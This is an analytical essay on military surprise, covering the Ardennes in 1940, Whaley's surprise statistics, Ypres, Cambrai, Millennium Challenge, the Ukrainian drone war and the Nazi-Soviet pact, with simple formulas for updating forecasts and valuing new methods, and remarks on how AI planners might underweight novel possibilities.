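Armies had fought along the German route through the Ardennes to Sedan before. The Germans won a decisive victory at Sedan in 1870, and French and German armies fought in the Ardennes in August 1914. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart visited the region in 1928 and reported that people greatly exaggerated its impassability. Gamelin himself had considered a German attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, but according to Shuster, the idea never came up afterwards in the main Allied planning talks.

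In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the Second Army in wartime, held exercises which indicated that the French could not hold the Ardennes against a German attack. His estimate of how long the Germans would need was within three hours of the time they took in 1940. The only response he got was an accusation of pessimism. People remember these exercises because they turned out to be right, and a command that runs many exercises will usually have one that fits whatever happens. But they prove that the French could imagine the attack and work out its timetable by ordinary staff methods two years in advance.

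The German method was less familiar, though the French had seen it in Poland in September 1939. There a corps under Guderian, mainly armoured divisions supported by dive-bombers, had driven through the north of the country as far as Brest-Litovsk. Jacobsen and colleagues note that the French drew some conclusions from this and formed armoured reserve divisions with heavy tanks to counter the kind of attack that had broken the Polish army.

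It was hard to judge from Poland how a German attack on France would go, and the German general staff, which had the best data, got it wrong. The American historian Ernest May, in *Strange Victory*, describes a meeting of the general staff on 30 September 1939. About half the German tanks had broken down or suffered disabling damage in Poland, and the operations staff saw no prospect of a successful offensive in the west before 1942. The army's leaders planned to tell Hitler that tanks would run into concrete, trenches and a much better enemy. Hitler thought Germany's advantage was temporary and wanted to attack at once, because "the enemy adjusts". The University of Sydney's review of the book, *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, makes the fair point that generals always ask for more time and equipment, so their doubts may have been somewhat exaggerated. Still, an analyst in Paris who thought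 that Poland was a special case held much the same view as the German army's leaders.

The French had warnings in spring 1940. Marty (2021), a French staff officer, describes one in *Le desastre de Mai 1940*, a letter published by an association of intelligence veterans. In late April he had to study a possible German invasion of Belgium and the Netherlands with its main effort at Sedan. French intelligence knew the German dispositions well, and most of the armour stood north of the Moselle, where it could take that route. Marty concluded that within 48 hours the Germans could have several armoured divisions on the Meuse at Sedan, ready to attack.

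His study then went to a colleague in the operations bureau, an artilleryman, who concluded that the Germans would need several weeks to bring up enough guns to break the position. Marty protested that this contradicted everything the intelligence service had learned about German methods, and cited Poland. He got one phrase added to the report, "subject to technical surprise".

Marty wrote this long after the event, to an association that wanted to clear the intelligence services of blame, so the details may not all be reliable. If his account is broadly accurate, the two bureaus agreed that the Germans could come through the Ardennes but disagreed about what would happen at the river.

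| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prételat's exercise, 1938 | The German attack through the Ardennes | Within three hours of the actual time |
| German map exercise | Crossing the Ardennes | Nine days |
| Guderian | Crossing the Ardennes | Four days |
| Marty, April 1940 | Reaching the Meuse with several armoured divisions, ready to attack | 48 hours |
| French operations bureau, April 1940 | Bringing up the artillery for the attack | Several weeks |
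| Events of May 1940 | Reaching Sedan | About two and a half days |
| Events of May 1940 | Crossing the Meuse | On the fourth day |

The German map exercise badly overestimated the time, and two of the French estimates were better than Guderian's. The French forecast that failed was the one for the artillery. It relied on a rule that nobody had listed as an assumption, that any major offensive depended on artillery, as Ng recalls it had in the First World War. At Sedan the Germans had fewer guns than the defenders, roughly 140 against 174, and used aircraft instead. As with the night drones on the coast highway, the situation at the river looked familiar but the likely outcome had changed.

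The phrase "subject to technical surprise" served as the kind of placeholder that Halpern and Rêgo suggest for moves a player can't describe, but no one attached a number to it or moved forces because of it.

### The surprise and the failure to recover

A 2023 article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the slow response, rather than the surprise, doomed France. The Germans' first footholds across the Meuse were fragile, and a quick counterattack could have crushed them, but French reserves took days to react. To show that a surprised army can still win, the article cites Israel, which lost the opening battles in 1973 and then counterattacked successfully.

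The French had information they could have acted on. On 11 May reconnaissance aircraft saw large armoured forces with bridging equipment moving through the Ardennes. The commander of the north-eastern front ordered the bombers to give priority to the area around Sedan, but the local commander ignored him and sent two-thirds of the air support to Belgium. French fighters averaged 0.9 sorties a day to the Germans' 4.0, and French bombers flew one every four days.

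According to HistoryNet, the Allied high command took four days to discover its error, which puts the discovery just after the crossing. Even then, in an account reposted on RallyPoint, General Aimé Doumenc of the French general staff showed Georges on the map that three armoured divisions were intact and could still throw the Germans back over the river, but Georges was unconvinced. Ng writes that the heavy tanks of one armoured division left the Sedan area to relieve a Maginot Line fort at La Ferté, where the Germans had staged a diversion.

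On the German side, Guderian made his own decisions. Once across the Meuse, he left one division to hold the crossing and drove north-west with the other two. Two days later his tanks were 40 miles into France. At that rate, if the French took two days to organise a counterattack, the front would have moved 40 miles by the time they launched it. Guderian claimed in his memoirs that all his decisions until he reached the coast were made "by me and me alone". Generals often make such claims in their memoirs, but the record does show how little control his superiors had. On 17 May his commander ordered him to stop and relieved him of command, but General von Rundstedt reinstated him.

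The German command was nervous and divided too. Its advantage was that German forces kept going by default when nobody intervened, while the French waited for orders. French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", with carefully prepared firepower and decisions made at the top, which suited a war in which both sides moved slowly.

The surprise was also harder to recover from because the Allied plan had sent the Seventh Army north. At Reims, it would have been roughly 100 kilometres from Sedan by road. The fighting in the north was some 240 kilometres away, and the armies there were already locked in combat. According to a French Army study of training between the wars (Armée de Terre, 2019), the Dyle-Breda plan left France without a significant reserve against an attack further south. The Germans also took a big risk, according to the same study. Their long columns of vehicles on narrow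 forest roads were an excellent target, but the Allies mostly failed to bomb them.

### Four explanations

Historians accept most of these events but disagree about which mattered. Shuster thinks the Allies lost the campaign at the planning stage, by preparing for a single enemy course of action. Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, argues that both sides had sound plans and that execution, including improvisation by commanders, decided the outcome.

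The disagreement between Frieser and Shuster depends on whether France could have recovered without changing its plan. Better commanders could have used the intact armoured divisions and bombed the German columns, which supports Frieser. The distances support Shuster, because an army that has marched into the Netherlands cannot come back in two days, however good its commander. Both could be right, because an army can tolerate slower decisions if it keeps a reserve, and a worse plan if it decides quickly.

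A different explanation is French doctrine. Robert Doughty's *The Seeds of Disaster*, on which Ng draws, connects French methods to conditions in France after 1918. The country was short of men, relied on conscripts with little training and could not bear another war as bloody as the last. Careful, centralised battles were a reasonable answer to those problems. Doctrine explains the slow French response better than the initial surprise. An army with a more flexible doctrine might well have made the same wrong guess about Belgium and then survived it.

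May argues that the main failures were in intelligence and judgment. According to the University of Sydney's reviewer, he found that the French services collected reports without evaluating them, and that nobody had the job of putting together ten reports of troop movements. Many false alarms between November 1939 and May 1940 made matters worse. Jacobsen and colleagues add that French intelligence was so good at learning German plans that the high command thought it could see through them. German intelligence, by contrast, studied how the French and British armies gave orders and concluded that neither would react quickly.

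May's account comes closest to induced novelty, because in it the Germans chose a plan partly for its effect on a slow opponent. But they chose it for the weakness it exploited rather than for its novelty. Manstein later said the Germans "just did the obvious thing" and attacked the enemy's weakest point. The attacker's optimisation described earlier also selects plans that exploit a weakness.

Historians also disagree on whether blitzkrieg, the fast attack with massed tanks and aircraft, was a finished doctrine in 1940. Frieser says it was not, and that much of it was improvised. Richardson's *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940* likewise finds no major breakthrough in how the Germans ran campaigns. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a more deliberate method, designed to avoid a long war that Germany would lose. The U.S. War Department's *The German Armored Army* (1942) describes the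 organisation of the armoured forces as complete when the war began, and says the Polish campaign tested it further. It relies on a study the French General Staff made straight after its defeat, when a fully developed German system was a convenient explanation.

The dispute matters for what anyone could have learned beforehand. A finished doctrine would have left traces in manuals, exercises and the Polish campaign. If Guderian improvised the dash to the sea, there was nothing to collect, and even a German planner with access to every file would have missed it. The evidence seems to favour a mixture of doctrine and improvisation. The armoured divisions and the air support had already fought in Poland, but Guderian had no order to go to the coast.

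### What a planner could have inferred in April 1940

Suppose the French had given an AI planner everything in their files in April 1940. If it learned from past campaigns, its main examples of German invasions would have been 1870, through Alsace and Lorraine, and 1914, mainly through Belgium. It would probably have favoured Belgium as the more recent route, but two cases are too few for a precise probability. Its records would at least have included fighting around Sedan in 1870 and in the Ardennes in 1914. A formula based on total forces would have predicted that the Allies would hold, because the totals were about even and the defender usually has the advantage.

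A planner that searched an engineered model would have done better on the route. It would have calculated from the roads and the speed of the vehicles that the Germans could reach the Meuse in two or three days, as Prételat and Marty did by hand. It would have got the crossing right only if its engineers had let bombers substitute for guns in the model. A language model that read the staff papers would have found two estimates, "48 hours" from an intelligence officer and "several weeks" from an artilleryman, and would have had to choose between them.

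None of these planners could have known that the Germans would come through Sedan, but all of them could have kept it as a serious possibility. It matters here whether a possibility is absent from a planner's model or only underweighted. An absent possibility is an unmodelled move, so it has no probability and no report can count in its favour. If the planner has only given a possibility less probability or importance than the evidence justifies, new evidence can still correct the error.

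Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the French had put a 10% probability on a main effort through the Ardennes and 90% on Belgium. Suppose also that a sighting of armour with bridging equipment in the Ardennes is five times as likely if the main effort is there. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × 5

so one report takes the odds from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of 36%. A second independent report takes it to 74%. If the French had started at 2%, two reports would have left them at 34% and they would have needed a third to reach 72%. Underweighting thus costs time, which was what the French lacked. With the Ardennes missing from the list, the reports could only have counted as evidence about some secondary attack. False alarms do their harm by shrinking the multiplier. If similar reports have come in all winter with no attack behind them, a new one might multiply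 the odds by 1.5 at most.

An underweighted possibility can also be one whose consequences the planner undervalues. Write p for the probability of the Ardennes attack, L for the extra loss if France has no reserve to meet it, and G for what the Seventh Army gains by going to Breda if the main attack does come through Belgium. Keeping the reserve at Reims is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If losing the campaign is ten times as bad as losing touch with the Dutch, the reserve should stay whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Sending the reserve north could therefore have been a mistake even if Belgium was by far the best single forecast.

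American doctrine now asks planners to test each plan against both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one. Shuster faults the Allies for neglecting the second, but Gamelin had considered it, and called a German move into Belgium "the most dangerous" because it could bring the fastest results. The test helps only a planner that judges the danger correctly, and Gamelin judged it by assuming the Germans would do what he would have done in their place.

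The evidence best fits the explanation that the French considered the Ardennes route but gave it too little weight. Many officers had thought about it, and one had calculated the timetable. The speed of the attack was less familiar. The French had reports from Poland and at least two good estimates of how quickly the Germans could reach the river, but they had no good precedent for tanks that crossed a defended river with air support in place of heavy artillery and then kept going without orders. The operations bureau came closest to missing a possibility entirely, because its model of a river crossing apparently didn't allow for one without weeks of preparation.

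France in 1940 therefore supports the strong claim only weakly. It supports the weak claim better, because the unfamiliar German tempo made French decisions come too late for about a week, and the Germans used that week to win. An AI planner might have combined the ten reports that nobody in Paris put together. But if its designers had valued the Dutch divisions as highly as Gamelin did, it could have assigned a sensible probability to an attack through the Ardennes and still sent the Seventh Army to Breda.

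## New weapons and tactics, and how long their advantage lasts

The broadest evidence on military surprise comes from Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), which covers 168 operations in 16 wars between 1914 and 1968. Whaley found surprise, deception or both in 115 of them. The other 53 involved neither and serve as a comparison. His cases include France in 1940, Pearl Harbor, the Normandy landings and the Six-Day War.

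Whaley divided surprise into five kinds, according to what the victim got wrong.

| Kind of surprise | What the victim got wrong | Share of 108 surprise operations |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where the blow would fall | 72% |
| Time | When it would come | 66% |
| Strength | How large the force was | 57% |
| Intention | Whether the enemy would act at all | 33% |
| Style | The form of the attack, including its weapons and tactics | 26% |

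The shares add up to more than 100% because most victims were wrong about at least two things at once.

Surprise in style is the kind of surprise most likely to involve something missing from an AI planner's model. Whaley found it in only 28 of the 108 operations in which the attacker achieved surprise. The category also covers unexpected details of otherwise ordinary plans, so fewer than 28 must have involved new weapons or tactics.

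Old tricks also kept working, which Whaley counted among his main unexpected findings. In ten of his cases, one side got hold of detailed documents about the other's plans. Five sets were fakes planted by the enemy, and the victims believed all of them. The other five were real plans lost by accident, and the finders dismissed four of them. An attacker who can surprise people with a trick from the last war has less reason to develop a new one.

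### What surprise was worth

Attackers who achieved surprise inflicted on average 14.5 casualties for each one they suffered, against 1.7 for attackers who didn't. A few battles that ended in mass surrender account for much of the gap. When Whaley removed the most extreme tenth of his cases, the ratios fell to 5.3 and 1.1, so the ratio was still about five times as high with surprise. Attackers were defeated in 35 of the 59 operations without surprise, but in only one of the 50 in which the victim was wrong in at least three of the five ways.

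These averages pool all five kinds, so they don't give the value of a new weapon on its own. In the trimmed data, the ratio was 6.3 for surprise with deception and only 2.0 for surprise without it. Deception may therefore explain more of the benefit than novelty does.

There are also good reasons to think the figures are too high. Whaley worked from cases that historians had already described as surprise or deception, and historians are more likely to write about the ones that worked. He says his data badly under-represent operations that involved neither. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he writes that a large gap between the two sides' casualties is a clue that surprise or deception was present. If he searched harder for surprise in battles with lopsided losses, his method created some of the link between surprise and those losses. He also concedes that his counts can't prove causation,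 since generals who think deceptively might be better generals in other ways.

Skeffington's later study, *Military Deception in Focus*, drew a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations. Earlier estimates had exceeded 80%, which suggests how much the selection of cases can affect the result. Nobody seems to have done a similar random-sample study of surprise. The direction of Whaley's result is probably right, but the fivefold figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

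Averages also say little about how long an advantage lasts. Four cases of new weapons or methods give a better idea.

| Case | What was new | Result of the main use | Follow-up | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypres, April 1915 | Chlorine released from cylinders | Four miles of front emptied in two hours | No plan to exploit it | About two days to hold a line |
| Cambrai, November 1917 | Massed tanks without a long bombardment | An advance of up to five miles in a day | Too few reserves and working tanks | Ten days to a major counterattack |
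| Millennium Challenge, July 2002 | A pre-emptive strike directed without much radio | Heavy simulated losses to a US fleet | Referees restored ships and later scripted the play | Never measured |
| Spiderweb, June 2025 | Small drones launched from lorries near air bases | At least ten or so aircraft destroyed | No second wave | Days to resume large missile attacks |

### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915 the German army released chlorine against two French divisions near the Belgian town of Ypres. By Whaley's account, the troops panicked, and within two hours only the dead and the incapacitated remained on four miles of front. The Germans pushed the northern half of the Allied position back about two miles.

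The Allies had plenty of warning. At the end of March, German prisoners described the cylinders and how they would work. On 13 April a deserter brought full technical details and a crude respirator. General Ferry, who commanded the French division that took in the deserter, warned his neighbours and proposed shelling the cylinders. His corps commander thought he was too gullible, and a liaison officer from headquarters rebuked him for telling the British without going through the proper channels. British aircraft looked for signs of an attack and found nothing unusual. Ferry lost his command after the attack, although his warning had been correct.

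An offensive normally required reserves massed behind the front, so the Allies were also reassured when they saw none. The Germans didn't expect much from their own weapon, so General Falkenhayn, their commander, had planned a limited attack with nothing to follow it. A planner that had learned to associate offensives with reserves would have made the same mistake as the Allies.

That also limited what the Germans gained from it. Two days later, Canadian reserves held the line despite a second gas attack and heavy casualties. The battle went on for another month and caused 47,000 German and 60,000 British casualties, plus the initial French losses. By September the British also had chlorine, and they used it at Loos. When the wind turned towards the British trenches there, Major-General Horne insisted on keeping to the programme, and his division attacked with some of its men disabled by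 its own gas.

The advantage of a new tactic could fade just as fast. In March 1915 the British attacked at Neuve-Chapelle after a bombardment of only 35 minutes, much shorter than the Germans expected. They took the trenches and opened a gap but had no plan for advancing through it, and a German counterattack stopped them the next day.

### Tanks from the Somme to Cambrai

An army can either try a new weapon on a small scale first or save it for one large blow. In a December 1914 memorandum that helped bring about the tank, Maurice Hankey, secretary of Britain's War Council, argued for saving it. Whaley agrees and complains that the army ignored the advice.

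The British first used tanks on 15 September 1916, during the Battle of the Somme. They had 49, and about a third broke down or got stuck before reaching their starting positions. The rest helped to take the village of Flers and badly frightened some German troops, but they were far too few to break the front. The Germans now knew about tanks and had fourteen months to prepare before the British used them in large numbers.

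At Cambrai, on 20 November 1917, the British attacked with almost 380 fighting tanks. They skipped the usual days of shelling, which would have warned the Germans and torn up the ground. Some units advanced up to five miles on the first day, farther than months of fighting had achieved elsewhere on the front. By nightfall 179 tanks were out of action, most of them because they had broken down or got stuck in ditches. The British had few reserves after heavy losses in Flanders that autumn. On 30 November the Germans counterattacked, partly with new infantry tactics of their own, and soon retook most of the ground they had lost.

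The success at Cambrai suggests that the first trial of tanks hadn't given everything away. The Germans learned from the early tanks, but some of what they learned was wrong. In April 1917 they captured two at Bullecourt and found that armour-piercing rifle bullets went through the plating. The model the British used at Cambrai had thicker armour. The British also needed the practice, since a machine that broke down a third of the time before reaching the enemy was a poor basis for a decisive battle. Hankey's advice makes more sense for a weapon like chlorine, which worked well the first time, than for the tank, which took a year of combat to become reliable.

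### The Millennium Challenge exercise

Millennium Challenge was an American military exercise held in July and August 2002 and set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. According to the official report by U.S. Joint Forces Command, the exercise took more than two years to prepare and combined live and simulated forces, with over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. The National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. The American side was called Blue, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing Red forces.

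This case is especially relevant to AI planners because Blue was testing a data-driven way of planning. DVIDS lists Operational Net Assessment, a shared database about the enemy's political, military, economic and social systems, among the exercise's four main concepts. Staff were meant to use it to find the links worth attacking and predict the effects. Its purpose was similar to that of the AI planners now being tested, though it was not AI in the current sense. The trade magazine SIGNAL reported at the time that the new technologies and strategies might improve operations planning as much as tenfold.

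Red saw Blue moving forces into the Gulf and received a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), the Red commander explains that he saw no option except to strike first, so he launched a combined attack with ships, aircraft and missiles. Red avoided radio where it could, sending its most sensitive orders by courier and signalling to aircraft from control towers with flashing lights.

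Estimates of the number of ships lost vary. A retired naval officer who examined the simulated hits judged that they had sunk or disabled major warships and amphibious ships. The exercise's controllers ruled that only four ships were destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. According to Van Riper, the controllers based their figure on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". Popular accounts often put the number at sixteen or nineteen. According to The Spokesman-Review, the 752-page official report acknowledges the loss of an entire carrier group but describes it as only "moderately unsuccessful".

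The simulation had flaws that helped each side. Blue's defensive missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, although correcting this took only one ship off the naval officer's list of losses. However, Blue fired far more of one new interceptor than the United States could have owned by 2007, so Van Riper warned against drawing any conclusion from its success against ballistic missiles.

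Blue's database contained much of what Blue needed, although accounts of the exercise often treat it as a defeat of data by cunning. It included a 15 July assessment that Red was training to have air-launched and surface-launched weapons reach an important American ship almost simultaneously. It also covered Red's unusual command methods. Even so, some of the staff modelling Red's communications assumed that if Blue destroyed the main network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. On 26 July Red rehearsed the air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and noticed no Blue reaction.

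It is hard to tell how heavily Blue relied on the database. Blue's commander praised it for making a planned raid on a terrorist group possible, but Van Riper says the information for that raid came from the exercise's controllers, who linked it to the database afterwards. Van Riper was an interested party and couldn't see Blue's deliberations. But if his account is right, Blue had good information and gave it too little weight, much as the French did with the Ardennes. The exercise is weaker evidence that novelty defeats a model, because the model had recorded the preparations.

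Nobody found out how quickly Blue could have recovered, because from 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's forces and controllers increasingly scripted the fighting. They had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and they refused its requests to use chemical weapons. Van Riper called the exercise "rigged". Restoring the ships was reasonable, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise landings that depended on a surviving fleet. But with Red under these restrictions, the later results couldn't show how Blue's planning would fare against an enemy free to adapt.

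### Spiderweb and the drone war in Ukraine

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones in Operation Spiderweb. Ukrainian agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on lorries. Drivers who apparently did not know about the drones took the lorries close to the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and pilots in Ukraine controlled the drones through Russian mobile networks. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

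Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. Even the lower estimate is a large loss to such cheap weapons, because some of the aircraft were bombers that Russia no longer builds.

Operation Spiderweb combined small drones, lorries and mobile phones, all familiar by then, in a new way. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, think that the appearance of a new technology is now less likely to cause surprise because information about inventions spreads so easily, but that new uses of existing technology remain hard to foresee. An AI planner could have data on every component of Spiderweb and still treat a base in Siberia as out of range if its model assumed that drones launch from Ukrainian territory.

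Spiderweb took about eighteen months to prepare and was hard to repeat, since Russia could search lorries and move its bombers. Russia made another large missile and drone attack on Ukraine on 6 June, so its ability to launch big strikes recovered within days, although its aircraft losses were permanent. The method still worked against a different defender on 13 June, when Israel used drones that its agents had smuggled into Iran to attack air defences and missile launchers. Israel had prepared its operation long before Spiderweb, and Iran had less than two weeks to learn from Russia's experience.

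The wider war provides better measurements of how fast a new weapon loses its advantage. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6%.

Drones have gone through several such cycles. Both sides learned to jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Russia then introduced drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. They appeared in small numbers in spring 2024. By early 2025 Russian crews were using many of them against the supply road of the Ukrainian force in Russia's Kursk region, and that force withdrew in March. Ukraine had faced the drones on a small scale for about a year without finding a good defence. It later expanded production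 of its own cable-guided drones and hung nets over supply roads.

A more recent cycle was much faster. In January 2026 Ukraine complained that Russia was steering attack drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Russia did not control the network, and by early February SpaceX was limiting service in Ukraine to registered terminals, which cut off many Russian users.

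A weapon can remain useful after the enemy has a countermeasure. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War*, estimate that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones fail to reach their targets, yet credit drones with about two-thirds of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. By 2025 these drones were no longer surprising, but they were cheap enough to be worth using even though most failed.

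Some adaptation takes far longer than weeks. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the improvised bombs that insurgents used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The basic weapon was centuries old, but its new uses arguably prolonged American involvement by years and forced the United States to develop expensive countermeasures.

### What novelty costs the attacker

Edward Luttwak's *Strategy* (1987) gives a general reason why unusual methods can work in war. A bad road may be the right choice because it is bad, since the enemy probably won't guard it. Luttwak calls this paradoxical logic, and it applies only against an opponent who reacts. In the convoy example, the fourteen-hour mountain track is the worst of the three roads until the enemy gets ready for trucks on the other two. Even then, the track takes fourteen hours and the trucks burn extra fuel. Luttwak stresses that surprise always requires giving up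 some strength, and an army that kept choosing the least expected option could exhaust itself before it reached the enemy.

The chlorine cylinders, for example, were in place by 10 March 1915, but the Germans had to wait six weeks for a suitable wind, which gave prisoners and deserters time to talk. Gas shells didn't need the wind to carry them. Fibre-optic drones have a smaller drawback, because the spool of cable takes up weight that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries.

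Keeping a weapon secret from one's own troops also prevents them from practising with it and their commanders from working out what to do if it succeeds. But rehearsals can alert the enemy. Red's practice flight over land in 2002 could have ruined its attack if Blue had paid more attention. Whaley found some warning of the attack in all his surprise cases, so a plan that needs perfect secrecy is unlikely to work. He recommended deception because it takes few resources and can make up for leaks, but he saw only a small role for it in hiding a new weapon.

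Michael Handel's essay *Technological Surprise in War* (1987) describes this as a trade-off between secrecy and readiness. A new weapon has the most effect if an army uses it in large numbers, with trained crews and forces ready to exploit the result, but this preparation involves more people and makes a leak more likely. Handel thought that technological surprise alone rarely decides a war, because the enemy usually has time to find an answer. Ypres fits his argument well. The atomic bomb is the obvious challenge to it, though Japan was already close to defeat when the United States used the bomb.

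Meir Finkel, a retired Israeli general, concludes in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies should put less effort into predicting surprises and more into recovering from them. He wants balanced doctrine, varied equipment, commanders who can improvise, and a quick way of passing lessons between units. One of his examples of recovery is the German response to "Window", strips of metal foil that British bombers dropped to blind radar. Britain had held Window back for more than a year, fearing that Germany would copy it. When Britain first used it, over Hamburg in July 1943, it lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%. A month later it lost nearly 8% of the bombers it sent to Berlin. Berlin was a harder target, but the Germans had also changed their tactics so that their fighters no longer depended on the jammed radars.

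Flexibility still depends partly on prediction, because a defender has to decide which spare equipment and reserves to keep. But a fast system for sharing lessons and a central reserve, as in the two-road example, can both help against surprises that nobody predicted. For AI planners, the time needed to correct the model therefore matters as much as the accuracy of its forecasts.

### When a new method is worth its price

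A simple formula brings these costs together. Write g for what each use of the new method gains and n for the number of uses before the opponent adapts. Write D for the cost of development and e for the lost efficiency per use, meaning what the same people and equipment would have gained by ordinary methods. Then

net value = g × n − D − e × n

The number of uses depends on the defender's recovery time. An attacker who can strike r times a week and faces a recovery time of T weeks gets roughly

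n = r × T

Suppose the opponent develops a drone that finds supply trucks at night. The numbers here are invented, with everything measured in destroyed trucks. Each raid destroys 12 trucks. Developing the drone used money that could have destroyed 40 trucks in other ways, and the crews for each raid could have destroyed 2 by ordinary shelling. With two raids a week and a recovery time of three weeks, the opponent gets six raids:

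12 × 6 − 40 − 2 × 6 = 20

The drone is worth having only if the defender takes more than two weeks to recover. The opponent breaks even after 40 / (12 − 2) = 4 raids, which take two weeks. If the defender recovers in ten days, the opponent gets only about three raids, and the result is 36 − 40 − 6 = −10. A defender that recovers within two weeks can therefore keep the drone from being a good investment even without predicting it.

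The same numbers can be used to work out when a small trial makes sense. Suppose the opponent begins with a trial that destroys only 2 trucks but starts the defender's three-week clock. The opponent then has five full raids left, and revealing the idea has reduced the net value from 20 to 10.

But the drone might fail on its first night, perhaps because its batteries can't stand the cold. Suppose that fixing the fault costs 5 trucks' worth of work and that the opponent can still make the five remaining raids. After a failed trial, the net value is 3. If the opponent skipped the trial and built a whole offensive around the drone, the failure also costs it the equivalent of 30 trucks, and the net value is −27. With f as the probability of failure, the expected values are

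full first use: 20 × (1 − f) − 27 × f = 20 − 47f

trial first: 10 × (1 − f) + 3 × f = 10 − 7f

The trial is better when f is above 25%. It would have been above 25% for early tanks, which often broke down before reaching the enemy. It was probably below 25% for Window, a simple device that the British could test over their own territory.

The formula leaves out some things that favour the attacker. It assumes that the gain stops when the defender adapts, but drones in Ukraine have stayed useful long after the surprise wore off. It also treats every use as equally valuable, although one use at the right moment might decide a campaign before the defender can recover. Development costs could also fall, for instance if AI tools get good at finding new methods. But the defender may copy the method and use it against its inventor, as the British tried to do with chlorine at Loos.

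## Political moves without precedent

A new weapon usually changes one or two entries in a planner's model, such as the range of a missile or the losses on a road, but a political move can change who is fighting, what they want and which actions they allow each other. When the neighbouring country accepted cheap gas and closed the valley road, it went from being neutral to being, in effect, an opponent, with a new goal and a new rule about who could use the road, even though the trucks, the guns and the road surface had not changed.

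There are also few past cases to learn from. The Correlates of War project, whose data political scientists commonly use, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, counting only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more generally that AI needs many opportunities for training, while war is rare. A model that sorts the 95 wars by five yes-or-no features, such as whether the two sides share a border, has 2⁵ = 32 groups, with an average of about three wars in each. Ten features give 1,024 groups, most of which must be empty. The same project has recorded more than 2,000 lesser disputes, which helps, but most of those ended without a war.

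Six powers can arrange their relations in about 14 million ways, because they form 15 pairs and each pair can be allied, neutral or hostile (3¹⁵). Most of these arrangements make no political sense and a planner can safely ignore them, but it is hard to know which ones. In 1939 the Japanese government wrongly ignored the possibility of a pact between Germany and the Soviet Union.

### The Nazi-Soviet pact

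Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in Moscow in August 1939. The two governments had spent years denouncing each other, and British and French officers were in Moscow at the time to discuss an alliance against Germany. A secret protocol divided much of eastern Europe between Germany and the Soviet Union. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September without having to fear Soviet intervention.

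Japan had signed the Anti-Comintern Pact with Germany in 1936, with a secret agreement directed against the Soviet Union, and was negotiating a closer military alliance. Its army was fighting Soviet forces near Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border. Shingetsu News Agency's *Kiichiro Hiranuma and the Three Foreign Policy Shocks* (2024) recounts how a Soviet counteroffensive overwhelmed the Japanese there in August 1939, the same month Germany signed its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union. Planners in Tokyo had reason to hope that Germany would keep Soviet divisions busy in Europe. After the German-Soviet pact they could no longer rely on that, even if all their reports about Soviet troops were correct.

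The Japanese cabinet resigned on 28 August, five days after the signing. *Resigns Office*, a press cable of that day, reported that Baron Hiranuma, the prime minister, accepted responsibility for the failure of the alliance talks. According to Time's *Japan Hardest Hit*, Japan had suffered more than any other nation affected by the pact. Germany had not set out to harm the Japanese government, but the pact brought it down within days, as few new weapons have done.

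Japan took much longer to settle on a new policy. The American embassy in Tokyo reported, in a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, a general view that a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union was not practical under existing circumstances. But *The Military Faction Conspires to Ally Japan With Germany*, part of the judgment of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, records that on 2 September a Japanese diplomat, Shiratori, told the German ambassador in Rome that support in Japan for a settlement with Moscow was growing. The fighting at Nomonhan stopped in mid-September. Japan allied with Germany and Italy a year later, and signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union in April 1941.

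The German-Soviet pact had more precedent than it seemed to. The two countries had cooperated in the 1920s, including on secret military training, and Prussia and Russia had helped partition Poland in the eighteenth century. Japan also had a warning in April 1939, when its ambassador in Berlin reported that the German foreign minister was interested in approaching Moscow. As with the Ardennes, the possibility was known but given too little weight. A model fitted only to German-Soviet relations since Hitler took power would probably have ruled it out. A language model trained on accounts of the partitions of Poland might have suggested it, though perhaps as one of fifty ideas.

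Germany wanted the 1939 pact with the Soviet Union mainly to avoid a war on two fronts. Hitler also hoped that the shock would make Britain and France abandon Poland, an aim closer to induced novelty. But Britain signed an alliance with Poland two days after the pact, and both Britain and France declared war on Germany on 3 September.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union shipped large quantities of arms to Cuba. On 19 September American intelligence agencies approved a special estimate of Soviet intentions, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognised that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but called such a move "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and rated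 a submarine base as more likely. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on the island.

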